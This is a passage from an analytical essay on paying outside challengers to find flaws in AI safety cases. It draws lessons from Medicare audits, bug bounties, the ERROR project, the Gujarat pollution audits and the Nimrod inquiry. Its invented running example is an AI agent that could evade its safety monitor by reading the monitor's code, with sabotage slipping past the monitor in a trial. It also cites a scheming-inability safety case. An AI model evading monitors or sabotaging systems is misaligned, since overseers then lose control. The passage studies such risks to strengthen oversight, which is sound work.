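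The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, reported that the contractors corrected just over $1 billion in improper payments during the trial, 96 percent of it overpayments. In fiscal year 2013 alone, they corrected about $3.75 billion.

The fee automatically weights findings by severity. At 10 percent, a contractor earns $1,000 for recovering a $10,000 overpayment for a hospital stay and $10 for recovering a $100 overpayment for a test, so no one has to rate either error. Splitting an overpayment into two findings doesn't increase the total fee. A contractor can still exaggerate by calling a legitimate payment improper.

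Contractors must therefore return the fee if the finding is overturned on appeal. In the trial, this applied only when a hospital or other provider won at the first level of appeal, so a contractor could keep its fee if it lost at a later level. The permanent programme extended the rule to every level. The agency later began withholding the fee until after the second level of appeal.

The agency also limited how many medical records an auditor could request. The later rules set a starting limit of 0.5 percent of a provider's paid claims per year, spread across different types of claim, and raised or lowered it according to how many of the provider's claims had been found improper. A separate contractor rechecked samples of the auditors' decisions. Auditors had to be at least 95 percent accurate and have fewer than 10 percent of their decisions overturned at the first level of appeal, with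 some exclusions. The agency lowered the record limit for auditors that missed these targets.

### Two sets of appeal figures

The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that providers had appealed 6 percent of the overpayments identified in 2010 and 2011, and had won 44 percent of those appeals. In surveys from about the same time and shortly afterwards, the American Hospital Association found that hospitals appealed nearly half of all denials and won roughly two thirds of completed appeals.

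Both can be true because the inspector general and the association looked at different claims. The inspector general counted claims of every kind, including small errors that a computer could detect and few providers would contest. The association surveyed hospitals that chose to take part, and their disputes often concerned expensive stays that a reviewer had judged medically unnecessary. Appeals also take years, so early figures miss many of them, and a success rate based on completed cases excludes those still pending. The same case can also count as a loss at the first level of appeal and a win at the third.

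Neither success rate measures how often the contractors were wrong, because hospitals choose which cases to appeal. But the two sets of figures imply very different penalties for a bad finding. If providers appeal 6 percent of findings and win 44 percent of those appeals, the contractor returns 2.6 percent of its fees. If they appeal half and win two thirds, it returns 33 percent. Contractors therefore lose fees for bad findings only when providers appeal. In a safety case, a busy developer might concede a mistaken objection because changing the text takes less time than disputing it, and the challenger would keep the money.

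Appeals also overwhelmed the system. The office that hears third-level appeals stopped assigning most new cases to judges in 2013, and in 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68 percent of the disputed amount if they dropped their appeals over short stays. Taking back auditors' fees after successful appeals works only if there are enough judges to decide the appeals.

### Easy cases and important ones

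The contractors concentrated on short hospital stays. In a 2015 study of audits at three academic hospitals, Ann Sheehy and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine* that contractors had alleged overpayment in 31 percent of audited stays. The hospitals disputed 91 percent of these findings. All of the findings concerned whether the hospital should have billed the stay as inpatient rather than outpatient care, not whether the patient had needed care.

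In a 2024 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the economist Maggie Shi found that these audits saved Medicare $24 to $29 for every dollar spent on monitoring. Most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients afterwards. The audits apparently discouraged low-value admissions, and Shi found no evidence that the affected patients were harmed. Hospitals also spent money on compliance, including software to assess whether an admission was necessary.

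Fraud is a better example of neglect. Contractors earned no fee for cases they referred to the authorities if those turned out to be fraud, and the inspector general warned in 2010 that this could discourage referrals. The contractors had referred two cases during the three-year trial. They may have seen little fraud, since they looked mainly at billing and medical necessity, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict neglect of important work that earns nothing. The appeals system, which let hospitals contest wrong denials, couldn't correct this either, because nobody appeals when an auditor fails to look for fraud.

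The rule that record requests must cover different types of claim partly addresses such concentration. A developer could similarly require challengers to examine several branches of a safety case before they earn anything for a second objection to the same branch.

The percentage fee is much harder to copy, because a deep flaw in a safety case has no dollar amount. The developer could pay a percentage of the repair cost, but a single cheap restriction on the AI agent might resolve the best objection, which would then earn little. Returning the fee is more practical when the dispute is about a fact. When a challenger claims that the monitor's trial included no sabotage of the login system, for example, an outside panel could check the trial records and order the fee returned if the claim is false.

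The same rule should not apply to every objection that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a challenger argues that the agent could evade the monitor by reading its code, and a new trial shows that it can't. The objection was still worth raising, because the developer needed to know before launch. If challengers had to return the payment whenever a trial went the developer's way, they would stick to objections that were certain to hold, especially misprints.

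## Programmes that pay for a search that finds nothing

When challengers are paid per flaw, one who finds no flaw in the monitor earns nothing, although the developer would like to know the result. The developer could instead pay for null results, which are documented searches that found no flaw of the kind sought.

Paying for null results is hard because a challenger who did no work can submit the same result as one who searched. The developer can examine a reported flaw directly, but when a challenger reports finding none, the developer can only examine the search.

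### How much a null result is worth

Suppose the company in the AI agent example thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its monitor has a deep flaw. A challenger then searches and finds nothing. Let *P* be the chance of a flaw before the search and *d* the chance that the search would catch the flaw if it existed. If challengers never report a deep flaw that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after the null result:

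*P*(1 − *d*) / [*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)]

| Search | Chance of catching a real flaw | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Confidence that there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 70% |
| Strong | 80% | 0.06 / 0.76 = 8% | 92% |
| Weak | 10% | 0.27 / 0.97 = 28% | 72% |

If the company requires the chance of a deep flaw to be below 10 percent before it launches, only the strong search changes its decision.

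If searches are independent, each null result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*, so 15 weak searches would lower the odds about as much as one strong one (0.9¹⁵ is about 0.21). The searches are not independent if, for example, all 15 people skip the monitor's code, because they will all miss any flaw in it.

Now suppose that half the challengers who promise a strong search do nothing, and the company can't tell which half. The average chance of catching a flaw drops to 40 percent, and a null result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 20 percent. The company therefore learns much less from an honest challenger's null result.

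### Google's research grants

Since January 2015, Google has paid for security research that may find nothing. The *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* offer $500 to $3,133.70 for research on new products or on ways to abuse Google's features. Grants for research on especially sensitive products, or on whether a recent fix worked, start at $1,337. A grantee who finds a vulnerability can also collect the ordinary bounty.

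According to the rules, Google didn't rely on higher bounties because it wanted to reward people for testing services that probably had no flaws left, and because it saw a benefit in knowing where bugs were hard to find. This fits the earlier theory, in which the prize needed to attract a search grows as the odds of success fall.

The company reported these totals for three years:

| Year | Grants | Researchers | Ordinary bounties |
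|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over $400,000 | over 180 | over $6.7 million |
| 2021 | over $200,000 | over 120 | $8.7 million |
| 2022 | over $250,000 | over 170 | over $12 million |

Grants therefore came to about 6 percent of bounties in 2020 and 2 percent in the next two years. The 2020 figure is unusually high because more than a third of that year's grants were Covid-19 support, according to Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2021). Grantees sent in more than 200 reports that year, which revealed more than 100 vulnerabilities. That is roughly $4,000 in grants per vulnerability, before any bounties. Most grantees already reported bugs to Google often, so they might have found some of these vulnerabilities without a grant.

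Google gave no outcomes for 2021, and Google (2023) gave none for 2022. None of the three annual reviews includes a count of the searches that found nothing, although those searches were the reason for the programme. The outcome Google publicised after the first year was a successful search, in which a grantee discovered that anyone could delete any YouTube video by changing part of a web address and earned $5,000 on top of the grant (Google 2016).

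Google does very little to check that grantees search. It asks them to fill in an optional survey about what they examined. It doesn't suggest a number of hours, saying only that the grant amount and topic give a rough idea of how long to spend. Finding nothing doesn't reduce a researcher's chance of another grant. Google relies instead on choosing people it knows, and on the bounty to motivate them to search properly once they have started.

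That may be enough for small sums. At $150 an hour, the rate in the earlier invented example, the largest grant covers about 21 hours, half of a deep search. But a researcher could receive several grants. Google expected to offer each participant three to six in 2018.

*Fixing a Hole*, a study of bug bounties by Ryan Ellis and colleagues, recommends this kind of grant for the most talented researchers. In *On Bounties and Boffins*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits examines the study's data and calculates that the top seven earners in Facebook's programme averaged $34,255 a year from it, while the top six across 61 HackerOne programmes averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits objects that inviting the best people and paying them regardless of results is hardly different from hiring a consultancy. The firm would benefit from this argument because it sells consulting, but the point is fair. A developer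 who pays for null results is largely no longer relying on a crowd, and should choose challengers as carefully as it would choose consultants.

### The ERROR project

Scientific papers are closer to safety cases than software is, and since February 2024 a project in Switzerland has paid people to look for errors in them. University of Bern's *ERROR* describes a four-year programme modelled on bug bounties, with 250,000 Swiss francs of funding. Reviewers examine a paper and its materials, data and code. They receive a base rate plus an amount that depends on the severity of the errors, as judged by the project's staff.

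In an essay reposted on Slashdot, Malte Elson, who runs the project, gave a base rate of up to 1,000 francs (about $1,100 at the time) and a reward for errors of up to 2,500 francs. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* puts the minimum for a reviewer who finds nothing at $285, or about 250 francs, so the guaranteed part can be much smaller than the maximum.

Authors get 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. These payments make sense for scientists, who otherwise have little to gain from agreeing to a review. A developer already has plenty to gain from a clean result, so paying its staff a bonus for one would give them even more reason to withhold files that could expose errors.

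By July 2025, the project had published four complete reviews, as Elson wrote in *The ERROR project*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. One of the four found a major error that affected a core conclusion. Elson still planned about 100 reviews, but at the pace of the first 17 months, the project would publish only about 11 by the time its funding ends in January 2028. Four reviews are also far too few to show whether the base payment makes people search more thoroughly than a bounty alone would.

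The project needs the authors' consent, and authors who doubt their own work are probably less likely to give it. So finding no errors in the reviewed papers doesn't show how common errors are in others. A developer that let challengers see only its best-prepared claims would create the same problem.

The reviews are public, along with the authors' replies, which gives some protection against idle searching because anyone can read what the reviewer did and try it again. Part of the work also leaves clear evidence. A reviewer who reruns the analysis and gets the published numbers has found no error, but has shown that the numbers can be reproduced. A challenger could do the same with the monitor's 194 successes in 200 trials, but the step from those trials to the claim that the agent is safe has no code to rerun.

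### Fixed pay for lead auditors

Audit contests paid most participants only for flaws, but some also guaranteed a fee to one experienced auditor. Sherlock's *Lead Senior Watson Selection Process* set the fee at 7,500 to 12,500 USDC (a dollar-pegged digital currency) a week. The lead auditor earned it for committing to take part and could still win money from the prize pool. The role also required checking the client's repairs and helping with judging. Sherlock chose the highest-ranked auditor who was interested. Candidates needed at least 28 days of past contests and a score of at least a quarter of the top five's average.

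The weekly rate depended on the auditor's rank among the candidates. A lead auditor who made little effort while others found serious flaws risked falling in the ranking and earning less next time.

Cantina's *Fellowship Steward Model* applies the same idea within a single contest. The steward's pay is nominally fixed but falls by 20 percent for every ten percentage points the steward finishes below the required leaderboard place. In Cantina's example, a steward in a $300,000 contest earns $36,000 for finishing in the top 40 percent and $28,800 for only reaching the top 50 percent. A steward who finishes below the top 70 percent gets nothing.

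These rules measure effort by comparing people who searched the same code, which works only when there are flaws to find. Cantina therefore suspends the formula when a contest produces three or fewer findings of high or medium severity, and judges the steward's performance case by case. A developer with a sound safety case would always have to judge challengers this way, because they would find few or no serious flaws.

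### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paying for honest inspections comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. A report that a plant met the standards was much like a null result, and an auditor could fabricate one without visiting the plant.

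Many apparently did. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left about half under the old system. For the rest, they changed four things:

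- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

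Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. For one air pollutant, suspended particles, auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the standard, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without standing out. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

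The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both the old arrangement and the new one at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors joining.

Average emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

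### What the flat pay did and what the checks did

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, flat pay and backchecks together, so their experiment can't measure what each contributed. The evidence they do have suggests that flat pay alone would have achieved little.

Under a flat fee, an auditor earns the same for real readings as for invented ones. Taking the readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average, so an auditor who switched from faking audits to doing them ended up about 5,000 rupees worse off. The fee made honest work affordable, but auditors must have had some other reason to do it. They may have feared the backchecks, or felt free to report violations now that the plant couldn't replace them.

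The accuracy pay probably helped too. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, but they jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the accuracy pay began. However, this compares one year with the next, and the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of the second year, so the jump might partly reflect who did the audits.

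The checks may have had an effect of their own. In the final season, when engineers had recently backchecked one of a firm's plants, the firm became more accurate at plants under the old system, where it had not expected any checks. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

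For safety cases, the old system in Gujarat may be the more important half of the experiment. A developer about to launch a product wants null results. If it chooses the challengers, pays them for null results and decides whom to rehire, they have a reason to find too few flaws, which is the opposite of defeater inflation. A regulator or a group of developers could instead fund a central pool and assign the challengers.

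### Checking that somebody searched

Repeating a search deters idleness much less in a safety case than in Gujarat. An engineer who re-measures a chimney always gets a number to compare with the auditor's. A second challenger can expose an idle first one only if a flaw exists and the second challenger finds it. With the figures used earlier, that happens in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent of repeats. If the developer repeats one search in five, an idle challenger has less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. Even when the second challenger finds a flaw, the first may have searched honestly and missed it, because a strong search misses one flaw in five.

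It would be better to repeat some of the work the challenger claims to have done, which requires a log. A useful log would list each attack on the monitor, with the code submitted and the monitor's response, so that a checker could rerun several of them. Hours would be a poor substitute, since Runtime Verification, an audit firm that competes with contests, warns that auditors' self-reported hours are often unreliable. The log would be harder to fake if the developer's system recorded it automatically, as the software at DEF CON did, although that contest didn't test whether logs can establish that a fruitless search was real.

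Suppose a checker repeats 20 percent of logged searches and recognises every fake among them. In the earlier example, the fee was $1,333, and faking a record took time that could have earned $300 elsewhere. A faker would collect 0.8 × $1,333, or about $1,066, on average, $766 more than the other work pays. Faking would still pay unless getting caught cost the challenger about $3,800 ($766 / 0.2) beyond the lost fee. Few people would post a deposit that large, but a challenger who expects years of work from the same pool could easily lose more by being excluded from it.

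A log can also be genuine but worthless, because an AI agent can run thousands of unimaginative attacks overnight and a check would confirm that it ran each one. To guard against this, a developer could ask for a preregistered search plan, in which the challenger states before starting which claims they will attack, what methods they will use, and what result would count as a flaw. A reviewer can then judge whether the search could find anything before the developer pays for it.

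A plan also makes the null result more precise. If a challenger plans 300 independent attacks of one kind and none succeeds, the company can be 95 percent confident that such attacks succeed less than about 1 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5 percent. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. The plan must also leave some time for following unexpected leads, since the structured review of Google DeepMind's safety case left a few significant points undeveloped. Google's grants specify a topic but not a method, and neither Google nor Sherlock lists a search plan among its conditions, so their programmes don't show how well plans work.

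Of these methods, only planting flaws directly estimates *d*, on which the value of a null result depends. The developer, or preferably an outsider, inserts deep flaws into a copy of the safety case and the system, then counts how many the challenger finds. Suppose there are three planted flaws, and the challenger must find at least one to be paid for a null result. If the chances are independent, a challenger with an 80 percent chance of catching each flaw passes 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.2³). A challenger with a 10 percent chance passes 27 percent of the time, and one who does nothing never passes.

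Three planted flaws are enough to expose an idle challenger, but too few to measure how well a good one searches. Even a challenger who finds eight out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 44 to 97 percent (95 percent confidence interval). Few safety cases have room for ten believable deep flaws, and the challenger might stop after finding one.

The planted flaws also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. Otherwise the developer learns only that the challenger can catch easy flaws and will be too confident in the null result. Ho and colleagues planted typos and McAleese and colleagues planted bugs to measure detection, but neither team used the method to decide whether to pay someone for finding nothing. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical 2012 paper by the economist Rahman that proposes a similar contract, in which the employer secretly changes something and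 sees whether the inspector reports it. Duflo and colleagues considered backchecks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies without anyone changing it deliberately.

Whoever plants the flaws could also sell their locations. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked whether scientists might put errors in their own papers, tip off a friend and split ERROR's reward. One of the project's leaders replied that it doesn't let authors nominate their papers or choose reviewers. A developer's employee who knew the locations could make the same deal with a challenger, who would then collect the fee without searching for real flaws.

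## How those who receive objections respond

Reporting a deep flaw does no good if the developer leaves the report in a queue. Most of the evidence on how people handle objections comes from software maintainers.

### What maintainers found hardest

Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*, studied maintainers who had fixed vulnerabilities reported through huntr, a platform that paid bug hunters for finding flaws in open-source projects. First, 51 maintainers listed the benefits and difficulties of reviewing reports. Then 90 maintainers, roughly a fifth of them from the first group and some from other bounty programmes, rated the 40 items drawn from those lists. The researchers also interviewed 17 of the original 51 for an average of 53 minutes each.

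They turned the ratings into scores that add up to 1 across 12 challenges, so a challenge of average difficulty scores 0.083. These are seven of the 12:

| Challenge | Score | Listed by (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters focused on money or vulnerability credits | 0.141 | 12 |
| Pressure to review quickly | 0.113 | 12 |
| Difficulty testing fixes | 0.112 | 5 |
| Overstated severity | 0.096 | 9 |
| Low-quality reports or spam | 0.094 | 22 |
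| Time spent on reviews | 0.066 | 10 |
| Duplicate reports | 0.043 | 6 |

In the statistical model behind the scores, the chance that a maintainer finds one challenge harder than another is the first challenge's score divided by the sum of both scores. Hunters' motives, the top item, has a 59 percent chance (0.141/0.237) of being found harder than overstated severity, which is a modest lead. The maintainers on huntr didn't pay the bounties themselves. As with curl, the hunters' interest in money took up the maintainers' time.

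Eleven of the 17 interviewees had received reports that overstated a flaw's severity. Seven mentioned reports of attacks that would work only for someone who already had administrator rights. One said hunters ticked the maximum in every box to see if they could get it through. But six found hunters' ratings accurate or nearly so. Six had also dealt with reports of little value, and one of them said that fixing the flaw left the software essentially no better.

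Six interviewees said a report's real impact influenced how soon they looked into it, as it should in triage. But hunters also pushed for quick answers. Three interviewees called them pushy, and two had felt threatened. One wondered whether a slow reply might tempt a hunter to publish the flaw or exploit it. If maintainers give in to this pressure, the most insistent hunter gets attention before a quieter one with a more serious finding. Seven interviewees described "software ego", a maintainer's pride in a project, which can make a report feel like a personal attack. The people who wrote a safety case may well react the same way.

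The study covered what maintainers found difficult but did not record which reports they left unanswered. Everyone recruited through huntr had confirmed and fixed at least one real vulnerability, so maintainers who had given up on bounty reports altogether are missing.

### Hunters who don't expect a critical find

An earlier study, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), used almost the same design with hunters. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Two of the researchers, Laszka and Grossklags, had built the earlier model of invalid reports.

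Three interviewees chose programmes mainly by how much they paid for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. One hunter preferred a programme without huge payouts because knowing it well let them submit more bugs. Three others specialised in severe bugs and cared less about the smaller rewards. The forty-hour example predicts this division, since a large prize means little to someone who doesn't expect to win it. Each interview covered only some of the factors, so these counts don't show how common either approach is.

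The hunters' biggest challenge was slow or missing replies, followed by dissatisfaction with responses, such as a lower severity rating or reward than they expected. Maintainers and hunters therefore have opposing complaints about severity ratings. Neither study compared the two sides' ratings of the same report, so the studies can't show which side is right more often.

Slow replies could also affect what challengers look for next. A developer can confirm a misprint in minutes, but may need weeks to test an objection to its main trial. If challengers are paid only after the developer accepts an objection, someone who finds a serious flaw waits longer for the money, and may look for flaws that are quicker to confirm next time.

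Maintainers rated points awarded for valid reports as the most helpful feature of a bounty platform, while hunters ranked reputation among their least important motives. A reputation score may therefore help reviewers sort reports more than it motivates hunters to write better ones.

### Why reviewers reject reports

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports. Reviewers had judged 1,400 of them (14 percent) invalid. That share is well below HackerOne's own figures for all reports, so successful reports are probably overrepresented among the public ones.

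Researchers listed the reasons for rejecting one common type of report, in which a system reveals information it shouldn't. Reviewers rejected some reports because nobody could reproduce the problem, the designers had intended the behaviour, or the system was outside the programme's scope. They considered other findings valid but too minor to act on. Statistics on "invalid" reports can therefore include both trivial flaws and serious ones that a reviewer underrated.

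Written reasons helped with later triage. GPT-5 recognised 29 percent of invalid reports of this type when given only their text, and 86 percent when the researchers also showed it similar past reports with the reasons for any rejections. It still rejected 11 percent of the valid reports, which would be a high error rate if one of them contained the only deep flaw.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for bias and found 259 pairs of reports with very similar text but different outcomes. The report with the better outcome came from the hunter with the higher reputation in 60 percent of pairs and from the one with the lower reputation in 25 percent. In the remaining pairs, the hunters had equal reputation scores. This suggests bias towards hunters with higher reputations, but some pairs went to different organisations with different rules, and two reports can read alike while only one describes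 a flaw that matters. A developer could easily avoid the problem by hiding challengers' names from whoever rates their objections.

### When every open item counts the same

Safety-case methods are stricter than bug bounties about unanswered objections. Under the rule Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply, a case with one open defeater is as incomplete as a case with 40, which should prevent a launch while a deep flaw is open.

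Under a deadline, the rule can still favour easy items. Suppose a team has 80 working hours left, 39 small objections that take an hour each, and one deep objection that requires a 60-hour trial. If the team starts with the small objections, it closes all 39 and has 41 hours left, too few for the trial. If it starts with the trial, it has time for only 20 of the small ones. The case is incomplete either way, but the team can report 39 of 40 objections closed if it starts with the small ones, and only 21 if it starts with the trial. Starting with the small ones also leaves just one item to relabel as a residual doubt before the team can declare the case complete.

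Barrett, Fox and colleagues give two reasons for dealing first with the easiest defeaters, which they call the low-hanging fruit. Doing so can quickly raise the calculated confidence in the top claim, and it may uncover a show-stopper sooner. The first reason is weak because they also call that confidence figure meaningless while a defeater below the claim is unresolved. The second is sound for a quick check that might reveal something serious, such as looking up whether a trial covered the login system, but not for correcting a misprint.

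### Five defeaters in order

Their method for choosing the order of work has three steps. The team first takes defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument. Next come those that would require the widest changes to the argument or the system if they held. The team then ranks the rest by a score:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater holds. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is the work needed to settle it, relative to the other defeaters. All three run from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights *w*.

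The table below applies the method to the five objections to the invented AI agent case. The values are also invented, and all weights are 1. The last column, which is not part of the published method, multiplies probability by impact instead of adding them.

| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score | Score if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the monitor's code | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
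| The summary has the wrong percentage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 50 | 0 |
| The trial left out the login system | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| One engineer is on call at night | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4.7 | 0.18 |
| One engineer is on call at weekends | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4.7 | 0.18 |

The misprint ranks first by score alone, and the deep flaw ranks last. This ranking doesn't depend much on the invented values. Probability and impact are each at most 1, so an objection that takes the maximum effort can't score above 2. A certain misprint with no impact scores 1 divided by its effort, so it scores above 2 whenever it takes less than half the maximum effort.

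The first two steps are meant to prevent this. The deep flaw undermines the inference from the trial to the agent's real behaviour, so it goes to the front in step one. Even if the team missed that, they should catch it in step two, because the company would have to abandon its plan to drop human approval. The full method therefore orders the objections correctly if the person sorting them describes them fairly. A developer can send the deep flaw to the back by filing it as a request for more test cases. A challenger can also abuse step one by presenting a quibble about a definition as a gap in the logic.

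Multiplying an objection's impact by how easy it is to settle gives a safer score, because an objection with no impact then scores zero. The deep flaw ranks first and the misprint last. Somebody can still correct the misprint in a spare minute, but it no longer takes up a place in the queue.

Reliable probabilities are hard to get. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters in a safety case about cyberattacks would hold. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62 and 73 percent. In the worked example, which uses made-up values, the impacts are only 0.08 and 0.03. With numbers this similar, the ranking would depend mostly on effort. Today's models might separate the defeaters better, but the weights would still need to be chosen carefully, and the paper recommends testing how much the weights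 change the ranking.

The score also treats defeaters as independent. The two roster objections have the same cause, so the team should settle them together. Barrett, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that some defeaters form groups, but they leave a method for handling them to future work.

### Accepting a residual doubt

Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe residual doubts as minor by definition, and the developer must assess the likelihood and severity of the harm before accepting one. They add that Assurance 2.0 doesn't appear to include a method for this assessment.

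In one example, a developer promises to take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack, which requires detecting the attack within one day. If detection might take longer, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks nobody has seen yet. The developer can call the doubt minor, but it has little evidence either way.

The company in the AI agent example has less excuse, because the challenger's rebuilt trial showed most of the sabotage getting past the monitor. It could still list this as a residual doubt under the wording "test conditions may differ from use", which is true and sounds harmless. A useful safeguard would be to require an outsider's signature before a doubt backed by direct evidence against a main claim can be listed as residual.

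### Recording what is still open

Defeater Cards, the documentation format that Gohar and colleagues propose, would make such relabelling easier to notice. Each card describes one defeater and gives its status as, for example, open, mitigated or residual. Three kinds of entry matter most here:

- Severity is how badly the defeater damages the reasoning, from a minor gap to a critical failure. The same field covers the possible consequences.
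- Likelihood separates theoretical concerns from probable weaknesses. It has no field of its own and belongs with severity.
- The rationale explains why someone raised the defeater or later dismissed it.

One sample card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The argument depends on several sensors being more reliable than one, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make their errors worse. The card rates the severity as moderate to high, citing two of eight test flights in which the drone took evasive action more than 1.5 seconds late. An auditor can dispute a rating like this because the card gives the reason for it.

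Filling out a full card for every misprint would take longer than correcting the misprints. A developer could keep one-line entries for trivial flaws and require cards for anything that might affect a main claim. Gohar and colleagues also expect that requiring a rationale will discourage frivolous objections, but it may do so less now that AI tools can produce a page of plausible reasoning in seconds. The group has applied the cards to several systems but hasn't yet tested how other teams use them.

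*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses a simpler format for its example, a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write product code. A single table lists 18 defeaters with the part of the argument each one targets, its status and its severity. Seventeen are openly listed as unresolved, in phrases such as "acknowledged, unresolved". Some severity entries also state whether more work could close the gap. One defeater is rated high but beyond the reach of further evidence, and another is rated moderate because a better definition would fix it. It is sensible to keep severity separate from ease of repair, since developers could otherwise start to treat hard problems as minor ones. But the company is fictional, and its case supports funding more work rather than deploying the agent, so the example doesn't show whether a real developer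 would be as candid when an unresolved defeater delays a launch, which is harder.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known safety case that failed to deal with its main hazard was the one for the British Nimrod aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and its report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in 2009. According to the report's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, 40 percent of the hazards in the safety case were still "open" and 30 percent "unclassified" when the contractor presented the work as complete. The critical fire hazard was among them.

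People involved in the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" and listed faults in the military's approach, including excessive length and missing the important points among the details. The Haddon-Cave Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

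The Nimrod case is only a partial precedent for defeater inflation. Paid challengers didn't raise the hazards, and the contractor left most of them unsettled rather than answering many and neglecting one. But the case shows that marking a serious problem as open doesn't protect anyone if the people who approve the system believe the work is finished. A developer should put its most serious open defeaters on the first page of the document the decision-maker reads.

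Evidence from AI is much thinner. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, lists the defeaters they found but not what the company did about them, so it can't show whether an AI developer would fix the small problems and leave the large one.

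### Who should rank the objections

Severity ranking lets a developer dismiss an awkward objection by rating it low. As with Code4rena's clients, a low rating can also save the developer money. Avoiding a launch delay is probably the stronger motive, since a delay could easily cost more than a $20,000 prize. Paying challengers from a central pool would remove the developer's motive to save on prizes, but it would still have a reason to avoid delays.

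Challengers can't do the ranking either, because they may overstate severity, as the maintainers found. An outsider with no stake in the launch or the bounty would be better placed to do it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers not being strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

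Outsiders need time to understand a case, however, and a developer may not have defined the terms they need. Google DeepMind claimed that its model couldn't cause "severe harm" but didn't define the phrase in its safety case. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A developer could use a higher threshold to give the same flaw a lower rating without disputing any facts. The two sides should therefore agree on the threshold before anyone submits an objection. The reviewers recommend that outsiders make their own assessment of how much harm a failure could do, then compare it with the developer's.

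An outsider can check the developer's ratings without rating every objection. If the developer has rated 39 objections as trivial and one is really a deep flaw, a random check of ten has only a 26 percent chance of including it. The outsider would do better to start with objections that the developer rated as trivial but expects to take weeks to settle. That combination is suspicious because most trivial flaws are quick to correct. A developer that tracks effort for its own planning already has a list of these objections.

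Challengers could also have a limited right to override the ranking. Each could choose one objection that the developer must answer in writing before launch, whatever its rating. With eight challengers, the developer would have to write at most eight such answers. A challenger who used the choice on a misprint could not use it on a serious flaw. Nobody appears to have tried this with a safety case. It would work only with named challengers, since anyone who could open a second account would get a second choice.
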